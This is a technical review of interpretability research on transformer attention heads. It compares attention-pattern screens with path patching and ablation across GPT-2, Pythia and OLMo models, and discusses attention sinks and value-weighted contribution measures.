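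Şahin and colleagues found out why by suppressing copying during training. Whenever a pair of tokens recurred in a text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss, so the model wasn't trained to predict it. This removed 31.7 per cent of the training signal. To control for the lost signal, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen positions left out. At step 5,000, this control model repeated random tokens with 93.5 per cent accuracy, almost the same as a normally trained model, while the model with repeats left out of the loss reached 13.3 per cent.

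The model trained without repeats developed fewer and weaker induction heads. Its gap in loss between early and late tokens worsened over training, while the normally trained model's gap suddenly improved. But when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly. The loss gap, which had tied induction heads to in-context learning, therefore mostly measured copying.

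The model trained without repeats could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks that should not be solvable by copying, its accuracy was 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the normally trained model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded the cases where it did, the model trained without repeats scored 22.1 per cent and the normally trained model 15.1 per cent.

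Function-vector heads still developed in that model and mattered for these tasks. This counts against the idea that a model must form strong induction heads before it can develop function-vector heads. But the model still had about a third of the normal copying accuracy at the end of training, so weak induction may have helped. The main comparison also rests on one training run of each kind.

In models above a billion parameters, the same induction heads can be true positives for copying and false positives for few-shot learning, provided they are not also function-vector heads. They are false positives for few-shot tasks on average, but may not be for particular tasks. On the ordinary version of three tasks that involve whole sentences, where the right answer could appear among the examples, the normally trained model scored 39.2 per cent and the model trained without repeats scored 9.4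 per cent. When the right answer could not appear among the examples, the normally trained model scored 4.7 per cent. On tasks like these, heads that copy from the examples may well be true positives.

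## One screening procedure on four tasks and three models

Naming an indirect object takes several kinds of attention head, and a researcher who starts from attention patterns has to guess those kinds in advance. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues avoided guessing by first finding the heads that affect the answer, then looking at where those heads attend.

### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked back with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the sentence about Mary and John, and a copy with three unrelated names. Then they replaced one head's output on the original sentence with its output on the copy. They kept all other attention heads at their original outputs, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLPs. If the logit difference fell, the head contributed to the answer without acting through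 later heads.

Wang and colleagues first found that three late heads strongly raised the logit difference and two lowered it, and only then examined attention. The three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To check, the researchers passed names through each head's output matrices and counted how often the same name was among the five highest logits. The rate was above 95 per cent for the three heads and below 20 per cent for an average head. An attention screen would have grouped these three heads with the two harmful ones, which are called negative name movers.

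Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend, and found four that stood out. When they patched all four, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These four are the S-inhibition heads, and about half of their attention goes to the second "John".

Tracing back one more step led to four more heads. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. Here, though, the induction heads pass on the position of the first "John" instead of copying a token to the output. Altering the position information in the four heads' output lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of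 that effect. An induction screen would have labelled the two induction heads correctly but misdescribed their role in this task.

Wang and colleagues started from effects, and their circuit was also incomplete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the logit differences. These stayed close when the removed heads were random or made up one whole class, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

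*Beyond Patching* gives independent support for the main heads. Its gradient-based method, which does not use indirect objects as a target, isolated seven heads in GPT-2 small that matter for this task, six of which belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Of the tasks tested, restoring the seven heads' contribution clearly improved performance only on indirect objects.

### Starting from the patterns

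In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu started with the kinds of head that earlier circuit research had described, screened three newer models for heads with matching attention patterns, and then ablated the heads that passed.

Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 MLPs in each layer. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of English text, and the other two were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages.

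Xu wrote 500 indirect-object prompts from 42 names, six places and six objects. Half mention the indirect object first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", and half mention it second. The other three tasks use 500 greater-than prompts about the years of a war or similar event, 118 series such as days of the week, and prompts that match people with cities. Every word that varies is a single token in all three models, so differences in how the models split text cannot explain the results.

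Xu's ablations used the mean over the task's own prompts, which may hide some effects. Wang and colleagues had rejected this mean for indirect objects because every such prompt repeats a name. A head that signals the repetition could therefore look less important than it is.

### Four screens for indirect objects

The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, after Xu ablated the heads that passed each screen.

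| Screen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Subject-attending (S-inhibition) | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In each model, removing the heads found by a different screen hurts performance the most. A researcher who knew only GPT-2 small might look for name movers first, but in Pythia 1B that search would return five heads whose removal improves the result.

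The previous-token result in Pythia is the largest in the table. Xu's summary of ten-draw controls has no entry for previous-token screens, so we don't know how much this result differs from that of ablating random heads. Ablating the same eight heads did not reduce accuracy on the greater-than task, though, so it probably did not damage the model in general.

The subject-attending heads in OLMo are less exceptional than Xu first thought. In the first control, removing random heads raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu described the contrast with the subject-attending heads as infinite. Over ten draws, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, so removing the subject-attending heads did 4.8 times as much damage. Xu's final list of outcomes still gives the ratio as infinite.

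A screen's ranking of its candidates can also be misleading. In OLMoE, the head with the highest name-mover score is also one of the four induction heads. Removing all four induction heads lowered performance by only 1 point, while removing the five name-mover candidates lowered it by 18. Either most of the 18-point drop comes from the lower-ranked candidates, or other name movers can compensate when the top one is removed.

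### Did earlier layers already hold the answer?

Xu explains the gain in Pythia by suggesting that previous-token heads in layers 1 to 7 lead to the answer, which is in the residual stream by about layer 9, and that the late heads only read it off. In support, Xu reports that removing "the entire late-layer set" also helped, by 8 points, but doesn't specify which heads the set contains.

A joint ablation counts against the simplest form of this explanation. Xu removed the five name-mover candidates together with the five subject-attending candidates, all in layers 8 to 13. Accuracy fell from 90.4 to 37.6 per cent and the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, making "John" about 1.6 times as probable as "Mary". If the finished answer had been in place before these layers, removing ten heads from them should not have made "John" the more probable name. The set of heads whose removal helped also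 can't include all ten, unless removing more heads undoes the damage.

The joint result also changes the conclusion about the name-mover candidates, which seem useless only while the five subject-attending heads are working. Removing the subject-attending heads alone leaves accuracy at about 57 per cent, and removing the name-mover candidates too lowers it by another 20 points.

The early and late heads look more like steps in a sequence than the redundant routes to the answer that Xu describes. If the routes were redundant, the model could do without either one, but it appears to need both. Removing the previous-token heads leaves accuracy at about 8 per cent, and removing the ten late heads reverses the average preference. GPT-2 small has a similar sequence, in which previous-token heads feed into induction heads, which feed into S-inhibition heads. The induction step is unconfirmed in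 Pythia, since removing the three heads that pass the induction screen reduced performance by only 1 point.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used path patching and reached a different view of the Pythia family. They found name movers in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also found copy-suppression heads, which attend to a name that appeared earlier and lower its logit. Such heads hurt the answer in GPT-2 small, but they help in Pythia because both names are already likely when the residual stream reaches these heads, which then lower the logit of the name that occurs twice.

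This suggests a compromise between the two accounts, in which earlier layers may make both names likely and the late heads may then choose between them. Removing heads that copy "Mary" would barely affect performance as long as other heads still suppressed "John", but removing both groups could leave "John" more likely than "Mary". Xu's subject-attending screen cannot distinguish a copy-suppression head from an S-inhibition head, since both attend to "John" and the screen doesn't measure what they write.

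The 7-point gain may have occurred simply because some of the five name-mover candidates are negative name movers, but Xu doesn't report ablating them one at a time on this task. The gain may also be chance, since removing random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

### Greater-than and successor series

All three models solve greater-than on 99.6 per cent of prompts. The candidates are the five heads that rank highest on the start-year screen. The logit difference for this task is the average logit of the later years minus the average logit of the earlier years.

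| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five start-year heads: accuracy | −68.6 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| Previous-token heads: accuracy | 0 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Ten random controls: accuracy | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

Among Xu's screens on composed tasks, the one on Pythia succeeded most clearly. Removing the five heads lowered the score by almost 69 points, while removing random sets of heads had no measurable effect. One of the five is a standard induction head, three attend mainly to the first token, and one fits none of the six standard patterns. The model's strongest induction head isn't among them. Screening only for the standard patterns would probably have missed most of this circuit, so it helps to write a screen for the task itself.

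In OLMoE, neither the previous-token heads nor the start-year heads clearly have the larger effect. Xu calls the previous-token heads the primary cause because removing them lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the start-year heads. On 500 prompts, that is 30 errors against 23. The logit difference fell more without the start-year heads (2.33) than without the previous-token heads (2.21).

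On the successor series, accuracy before ablation was between 76 and 81 per cent.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five successor candidates | −38.1 | −80.5 | −1.7 |
| Previous-token heads | −28.0 | | −57.6 |
| Ten random controls | −21.0 ± 29.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

OLMoE shows the sharpest contrast between attention pattern and effect. Its top successor candidate puts 95 per cent of its attention on the current item, as the screen requires, but removing all five candidates changed the score on only two of the 118 prompts. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered the score more on average, and removing the eight previous-token heads lowered it by 68 prompts.

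Xu says the previous-token result has a clean control but does not give the control's figures. At least one of the eight heads is in the first layer, where random ablations can be very destructive. However, removing the same eight heads raised OLMoE's accuracy on indirect objects, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the previous-token result.

In Pythia the two groups overlap, because the top successor candidate is also the model's strongest previous-token head (selectivity 98 million). The drops of 38 and 28 points are therefore not evidence for two separate mechanisms. The control is also weak. Random sets changed accuracy by between −73 and +1 points, and some lowered it nearly twice as much as the candidates did.

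The prompts are narrower than the task's name suggests. Of the 118, 94 are runs of consecutive numbers, 12 are series of months, 7 are series of days and 5 are series of ordinals, so the scores mainly measure counting.

### When only the margin moves

In two cases, ablation reduced the logit difference but left accuracy almost unchanged. When Xu removed OLMoE's subject-attending heads, "Mary" fell from about 52 times as probable as "John" to about 2.6 times. In OLMo, removing the start-year heads cut the greater-than logit difference from about 5.0 to 3.0, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

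Xu infers that one component of OLMoE, the name movers, determines which name gets the higher logit, and another, the subject-attending heads, determines by how much, but the results don't establish this separation. The logit difference falls from 3.95 to 0.95 but stays positive, so the same name would still have the higher logit even if the ablation had weakened the mechanism that selects it.

OLMoE's heads may divide the task differently. Most of the model's errors are words other than names, so its name movers may raise the logits of names above those of other words, and its subject-attending heads may distinguish "Mary" from "John". Measuring the logits of both names and of the highest-scoring other word after each ablation would test this.

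Greater-than accuracy has a different weakness. Xu counts any two-digit number above the starting year as correct, and no start is later than 88. A model that ignored the starting year and always answered "99" would get every prompt right. OLMo's accuracy might therefore stay high even if the ablation removed its ability to compare years, as long as it defaults to a late year. Pythia's accuracy collapsed under the corresponding ablation, so its default must be different.

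Xu recommends reporting both measures in future work. The ten-draw controls in Xu's summary cover accuracy only, so they can't show how unusual the 3-point fall in OLMoE's logit difference is.

### Five outcomes and their thresholds

Xu sorts the results into five categories. The sorting rules use the size of the candidates' effect divided by the size of the average control effect.

| Outcome | Rule |
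|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect of any screen for that model and task, with a ratio of at least 3 |
| Secondary cause | Substantial effect, typically at least 10 points, with a ratio of at least 3, but another screen has a larger one |
| Correlate | Little or no effect; the heads show the pattern, and late-layer ablation suggests that the answer was already present |
| Interferer | Ablation improves performance, both for the group and for individual heads |
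| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the control, or a ratio of at most 2 |

The categories are more useful than "circuit found" and "no circuit found", but the ratio is a poor measure. The next table adds the difference between the candidates' effect and the control average, in standard deviations of the ten control draws. A negative difference means that removing the candidates did more harm than removing random heads.

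| Screen and model | Effect | Control | Ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover, Pythia 1B | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | | +1.1 |
| Name-mover, OLMo 1B | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Name-mover, OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | −3.4 |
| Subject-attending, Pythia 1B | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | −3.9 |
| Subject-attending, OLMo 1B | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | −2.7 |
| Subject-attending, OLMoE | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | | +0.9 |
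| Successor, Pythia 1B | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Successor, OLMo 1B | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Successor, OLMoE | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 | | +0.6 |

Xu singles out the ratio of 34 for OLMoE's name movers as the largest in the study. By distance, Pythia's subject-attending heads stand out slightly more, although their ratio is only 7.4. The ratio of 34 is also unstable because the control average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the true average were −2.1 instead of −0.5, the ratio would be about 9. The distances are rough too, but a control average near zero doesn't inflate them.

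Some of Xu's labels do not follow the rules for assigning them. Xu lists OLMo's name-mover screen as a partial secondary cause, but its ratio of 1.8 is below the required 3, and at 0.8 standard deviations from the control it meets both definitions of a null. Xu also names the successor screen as the primary screen for OLMo and as one of two primary screens for Pythia, with ratios of 1.4 and 1.8. Ratios between 2 and 3 have no category.

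The oddest result came from removing OLMoE's previous-token heads, which raised accuracy on indirect objects by 26 points. Xu calls this a null because no individual head produced the gain. That label fits badly, since a null should mean an effect close to the control. "Interferer" doesn't fit either, because its rule requires individual heads to do harm. OLMoE already ranked "Mary" above "John" almost every time, so nearly all of the gain must come from prompts where some other word had been the top answer. The previous-token heads seem to promote such words, so removing them reveals little about how the model chooses between the names.

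Pythia's name-mover screen could plausibly fit any of three categories. Xu calls it a correlate but acknowledges that it borders on an interferer, and it is also close to the cut-off for a null. Xu's only clear interferer is on the task that matches people with cities.

Most of these problems would disappear if researchers chose the metric in advance and reported where the candidates rank among many random sets. They could then describe improvement and harm separately instead of giving both the same label.

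### Was GPT-2 small too small?

Xu could have checked the screens on GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads by other means. Xu ruled this out, saying that GPT-2 at 124 million parameters can't do the task. The model Xu tested gave the right name on 13 per cent of prompts and preferred it to the wrong one on 57 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

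The original GPT-2 small is far better than that. Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), it completed 300 prompts and gave the right name on 79.7 per cent of them.

Xu probably tested a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists "GPT-2 124M" as a reproduction of GPT-2's design trained on FineWeb, a newer collection of web text. Its failure shows that this training run did not produce the ability, but not that 124 million parameters are too few. The study therefore lacks a test of whether the screens find the right heads when those heads are already known.

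Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found that accuracy depends heavily on an apparently irrelevant word. GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and only 19 of the other 255. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75 and 93 per cent when they generated new sets of prompts. Xu's prompts use six objects, so one such word could noticeably shift a model's score.

Their search for the cause also produced a false positive. One sparse autoencoder feature was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts and on only 3 of the 239 successful ones. It responds to cryptographic keys, so they first supposed that it interfered with the choice of name. But removing it from the "keys" prompts did not improve accuracy, which went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. The feature tracked the word associated with failure.

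### Do circuits transfer between models?

Findings about individual heads don't transfer, even between stages of one training run. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia 160M through 300 billion training tokens. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role late in training, just as another head took it up. Performance stayed stable through these changes.

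The kinds of head were more durable. In each Pythia model, name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70 per cent of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference, and most of the earlier steps also scored above 50 per cent. Among the exceptions, the circuit in Pythia 160M had no duplicate-token heads. These shares compare heads only with one another, so they don't show how much of the answer comes from MLPs. All the models come from one family and were trained on the same data.

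Xu goes further and concludes that the same ability rests on different kinds of head in different model families. Xu finds that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have both the same primary screen and the same effect size. This is a weak claim, since two effect sizes will rarely be exactly equal. The previous-token screen comes first for OLMoE on three of the four tasks and for OLMo on one.

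The models also look more alike if we ignore which screen ranks first, because subject-attending heads seem to matter in all three. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 33 points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo, and removed most of OLMoE's logit difference. They rank second in Pythia because previous-token heads have an even larger effect, and they drop out of the ranking in OLMoE because it uses accuracy rather than logit difference.

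Xu proposes from OLMoE's results that mixture-of-experts models of this size perform composed tasks by building on previous-token heads, and names other models on which to test this. The evidence is thin because it comes from one mixture-of-experts model, so any peculiarity of that training run would look like an effect of the design. The previous-token heads also lead by only seven prompts on the greater-than task.

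A screen that works in one model can fail in a related one. In a preliminary analysis using path patching, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium also has a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them don't attend to either name. A name-mover screen would miss those heads. Path patching can detect them because it doesn't depend on where a head attends.

A model may use more than one circuit for the same task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits prompt by prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fall into families that depend on which name comes first. One of GPT-2 small's name movers belongs to the circuits for both orders, but the signals that direct its attention in the two orders have negative similarity. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that S-inhibition heads mainly send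 the position of the first "John", since that position changes with the order. Xu's screens average attention over both orders, so a head that works in only one order gets a lower score and may not reach the top five.

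## Attention sinks, heads with several jobs, and what attention weights leave out

In Xu's fourth composed task, a model has to match people with cities, as in "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in". When Xu removed the five heads in Pythia 1B that best fit the expected attention pattern, accuracy rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Xu attributes this to attention sinks, since four of the five heads usually attend most strongly to the first token, regardless of the text.

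### Why heads attend to the first token

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reviews a common explanation that sinks form because attention weights have to sum to one. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to a marker that opens every text. They also measured the head's value vectors, which are what it copies from each position before the attention weights scale them. The marker's value vector was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it attends to the marker.

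"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that large models need idle heads because attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors too similar. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt spread much further without the opening marker. In small models trained on texts of different lengths, sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and common at longer lengths. This fits the paper's account, but a longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid.

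*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable for one simple task. At a trigger token, the model must write the average of the preceding tokens, excluding the first, and it must write nothing at any other position. If a head gave real weight to an ordinary token where it should write nothing, its output could stay near zero only if its matrices turned that token into almost nothing. But then the token would also be missing from the average at the trigger, so the weight must go to the first token instead. The proof guarantees this at every position except the trigger in a one-layer model, but only at some position in some layer of a deeper model. If the weights don't have to sum to one, a model can do the task without a sink.

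Some sinks do more than keep a head idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds in image models with similar attention patterns. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero, while in the other it has a normal length, so the head adds much the same vector at many positions. They did not test language models, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that Llama 3.1 8B's text predictions got steadily worse as they shrank the first token's value vectors. These vectors point slightly against other tokens' value vectors and may cancel the combined effect of many small attention weights.

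*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink parameter, built in as an alternative to the first token, absorbed the surplus attention in some heads, while others kept using the first token.

### How many heads are sinks

Xu counts every head labelled as a first-token head, a label that requires a selectivity of at least 30. Barbero and colleagues count heads whose attention to the first token averages at least 80 per cent.

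| Model | Share of heads counted as sinks | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 43% | Selectivity of 30 |
| Pythia 410M | 58% | Selectivity of 30 |
| Pythia 1B | 54% | Selectivity of 30 |
| OLMoE | 68% | Selectivity of 30 |
| OLMo 1B | 78% | Selectivity of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 80% of attention |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 80% of attention |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% | 80% of attention |

Xu's criterion is much looser, although the two sets of percentages look similar. In a 256-token prompt, a head can reach a selectivity of 30 against a uniform baseline with only 12 per cent of its attention. A head that Xu labels a sink may therefore send most of its attention elsewhere.

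Xu attributes the gap between Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B to their training data, arguing that they have the same architecture. Both are dense models, but OLMo follows the Llama design and Pythia follows an older one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training data from that of architecture.

### Why did removing the heads help Pythia?

The ablation raised the share of matching prompts on which Pythia 1B's top answer was the right city from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent. Before the ablation, the model ranked the right city above the wrong one on 73.2 per cent of these prompts, so at least 13 points of the 37-point gain must have come from prompts on which it had ranked the wrong city higher. The rest could have come from prompts on which the top answer had been some other word. Removing one random set of heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

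Xu concludes that the four sink heads had been adding a signal from the first token that competed with the real computation. Two details count against this. First, Xu assigned the sink label with the standard six-pattern screen, which uses random tokens. Second, on the city prompts, each of the five heads gives the right city 30 to 40 per cent of its attention and the wrong city 20 to 34 per cent, which leaves at most half for the first token.

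Second, Xu used mean ablation, which would preserve a constant signal from the first token and remove only what varies between prompts, such as whatever the head copies from the two cities. Xu's explanation could still hold if the heads' attention to the first token varies a lot between prompts.

Perhaps these heads lower the logits of the cities they attend to, like the copy-suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues found in other Pythia models. The heads attend slightly more to the right city, so removing them would raise its logit relative to those of both the wrong city and other words, as happened here. This would also explain why some of them are useful elsewhere. Two of the five are among the subject-attending heads whose joint removal hurt Pythia on indirect objects, a task where the subject, such as "John", is the wrong answer and lowering its logit helps. Xu did not measure which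 logits the heads raise or lower, so this remains a guess.

### Excluding the sinks

Xu next excluded every sink head from the ranking and took the five best remaining heads. Removing these five from Pythia lowered its accuracy from 49.0 to 32.8 per cent, and Xu describes them as the real circuit that the filter recovered.

The filter added less than this suggests. Three of the five heads in the filtered set are induction heads, and two of those belong to the three-head set that Xu had found with the induction screen. Removing the three-head set lowered accuracy by 13.8 points, compared with 16.2 for the filtered set. Xu gives no random control for the filtered set. The filtered set also contains the one head from the original five that is not a sink, and removing that head alone had raised accuracy by at least 13 points.

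In OLMo 1B, the filter discarded the heads that mattered for the task. Xu labels all five original candidates as sinks, but removing them together lowered accuracy by 26.6 points, from 79.0 per cent. Xu also removed them one at a time.

| OLMo 1B head | Change in accuracy when removed alone, in points |
|---|---|
| Layer 14, head 15 | −17 |
| Layer 12, head 8 | −10 |
| Layer 13, head 1 | −6 |
| Layer 2, head 7 | +0.4 |
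| Layer 12, head 9 | +13 |

Three of the heads support the task, one has almost no effect and one interferes with it. After the filter, removing the top five heads lowered performance by only 0.8 points. With 78 per cent of OLMo's 256 heads labelled as sinks, only about 56 were left to choose from.

Neither version of the screen found heads that mattered much in OLMoE. Removing the original five heads lowered accuracy by 9 points, compared with about 6 for random heads, and removing the filtered five raised it by 3. Removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 38 points.

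Xu concludes that researchers should ablate each candidate separately instead of relying on the filter. The OLMo results support this, since the label did not indicate which sinks were useful.

### Single ablations do not add up

Xu also states that the effect of removing a group of heads is approximately the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Xu's results contradict this. In Pythia, removing each of the five heads alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, for a total of between 75 and 105 points. Removing all five together raised it by only 37. Accuracy could have risen by at most 51 points, but the group result was well below that limit too. Removing different heads one at a time probably corrects many of the same prompts.

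In OLMo, the sum of the single effects instead underestimates the group's effect. The single effects add up to a loss of about 20 points, but ablating the group caused a loss of 27. The sum was also too low for the four heads in the secret-code model. Single ablations can therefore show which heads do harm in an otherwise intact model, but not how much a group of heads does together.

### Heads with several jobs

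One label is not enough to describe head 8 in layer 12 of OLMo. Xu's standard screen labels it a sink, but it also passes the induction screen, ranks among the top five for both name-moving and greater-than, and helps match people with cities. These results all come from narrow sets of prompts. Luger and colleagues found with HeadVis that a head's behaviour on ordinary text can be broader still.

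One of their heads, in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5, was already known to help measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, when the model splits a year or a long word into two pieces, the head also attends from the second piece to the first. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

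To check whether these were separate behaviours, Luger and colleagues compared the head's queries, keys and outputs across the three cases. All three formed distinct clusters. They are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated jobs, but they did not try to split it into simpler heads that together reproduce it, which they consider a more direct test.

On a prompt full of long words, a screen could easily mistake this head for a previous-token head, because the first piece of a two-piece word is one position back. Ablating the head would not separate its jobs, since that removes all of them at once. Even a correct description of one job can fail for some inputs it seems to cover. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the model splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

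A second head, which earlier work had identified as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, had a more general job. It attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied that content to the output. It also did this in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. On ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions.

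The features involved differed from case to case, but the head's key matrix maps different kinds of "relevant content" to similar vectors, so the head treats them much alike. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one job rather than several, though they stress that they checked only a handful of examples. A multiple-choice screen would correctly find this head, but naming it after the task would describe it too narrowly.

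### Where a head reads and what it writes

Even a head with a single job can mislead a screen, because attention weights do not include the size of what the head copies. Suppose a head at the final "to" gives "Mary" 0.9 of its attention and "store" 0.1. If the value vector at "Mary" has length 0.5 and the one at "store" has length 10, the two contributions have lengths

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for "Mary"

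0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for "store"

The head would easily pass a screen for attention to "Mary", yet most of its output comes from "store".

Direction matters too, because value vectors can reinforce or cancel one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure each token's share of an output vector o as

shareⱼ = Aⱼ · (|vⱼ| / |o|) · cos θⱼ

where Aⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector as the head writes it to the residual stream, and θⱼ is the angle between vⱼ and o. The shares sum to one, and a token that works against the output has a negative share. In the example, the result depends on how the two value vectors point.

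| Directions of the two value vectors | Share from "Mary" | Share from "store" |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| At right angles | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Opposite | −0.82 | 1.82 |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure by deleting value vectors from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Deleting the vectors with the largest shares harmed the models' predictions more than deleting those with the largest attention weights, and deleting the vectors with the smallest shares did less harm than deleting those with the smallest attention weights. The main comparison left the sinks in place, because deleting them does so much damage that it would have counted heavily against attention weights.

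In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in shares among tokens after the first, but only 8 per cent at the first token. Multiplying the weights by the cosine raised the figure for later tokens to 83 per cent.

A screen could use these shares instead of attention weights, which would expose the head in the example. It would still produce false positives, because the shares describe a token's contribution to the attention output, and later layers may not use that output for the task.

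Attention weights also don't show what is stored at the position a head reads. In a passage about a trip to Zambia that Luger and colleagues examined, a head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and the later head tends to attend from a place name to something that does not belong with that place. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A screen for attention to words about Zambia would have missed this link.

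### From the explanation dispute to tracing attention

A dispute over similar problems followed Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper, "Attention is not Explanation". As Kadem and Zheng recount, Wiegreffe and Pinter answered later that year by distinguishing plausible explanations, which fit human intuition, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Attention patterns can be plausible without being faithful.

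In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg described how to test whether an explanation is faithful. Removing the parts identified as important in the explanation should harm the model's performance, and removing the other parts should not. Kadem and Zheng point out that this test assumes each part matters independently of the rest, which is often untrue of attention heads.

To improve the measurement, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector. Under this norm-based analysis, "store" would be the larger contributor in the example above, but the analysis doesn't account for the vector's direction.

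Attention weights still matter, because where heads attend can be the main thing a model has yet to learn. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared Pythia models just before and just after they learned to complete a particular prompt. They copied only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later model into the earlier one, and this recovered most of the improvement. But they chose the heads by measuring the effect of copying each pattern, so the result doesn't show that a researcher could identify those heads just by looking at their attention patterns.

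In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use learned features to explain both why a head attends to a position and what it passes on. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a sum of terms, most of which pair a feature at the query position with a feature at the position being read. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contributed most to the score.

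For the second question, they calculate how strongly a head links a source feature s to a target feature t in the next layer:

link = aₛ · aₜ · (dₜ · W dₛ) · A

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the two features, dₛ and dₜ are their directions, W is the head's output matrix and A is its attention weight. If W does not turn the source feature into something similar to the target feature, the link is close to zero even when A is 0.9.

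They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The heads that carried "Sally" forward were responding partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from what these heads matched against, the model gave generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention fixed. This suggests that the other heads compensate when their attention can change.

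A screen based on position alone would also confuse heads that have opposite effects. When the model is asked whether a banana is a given colour, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, as with yellow, and contribute to "Yes". Other heads attend between the same positions if the two conflict, as with red, and contribute to "No". A screen that averaged attention over true and false statements would give both groups a middling score.

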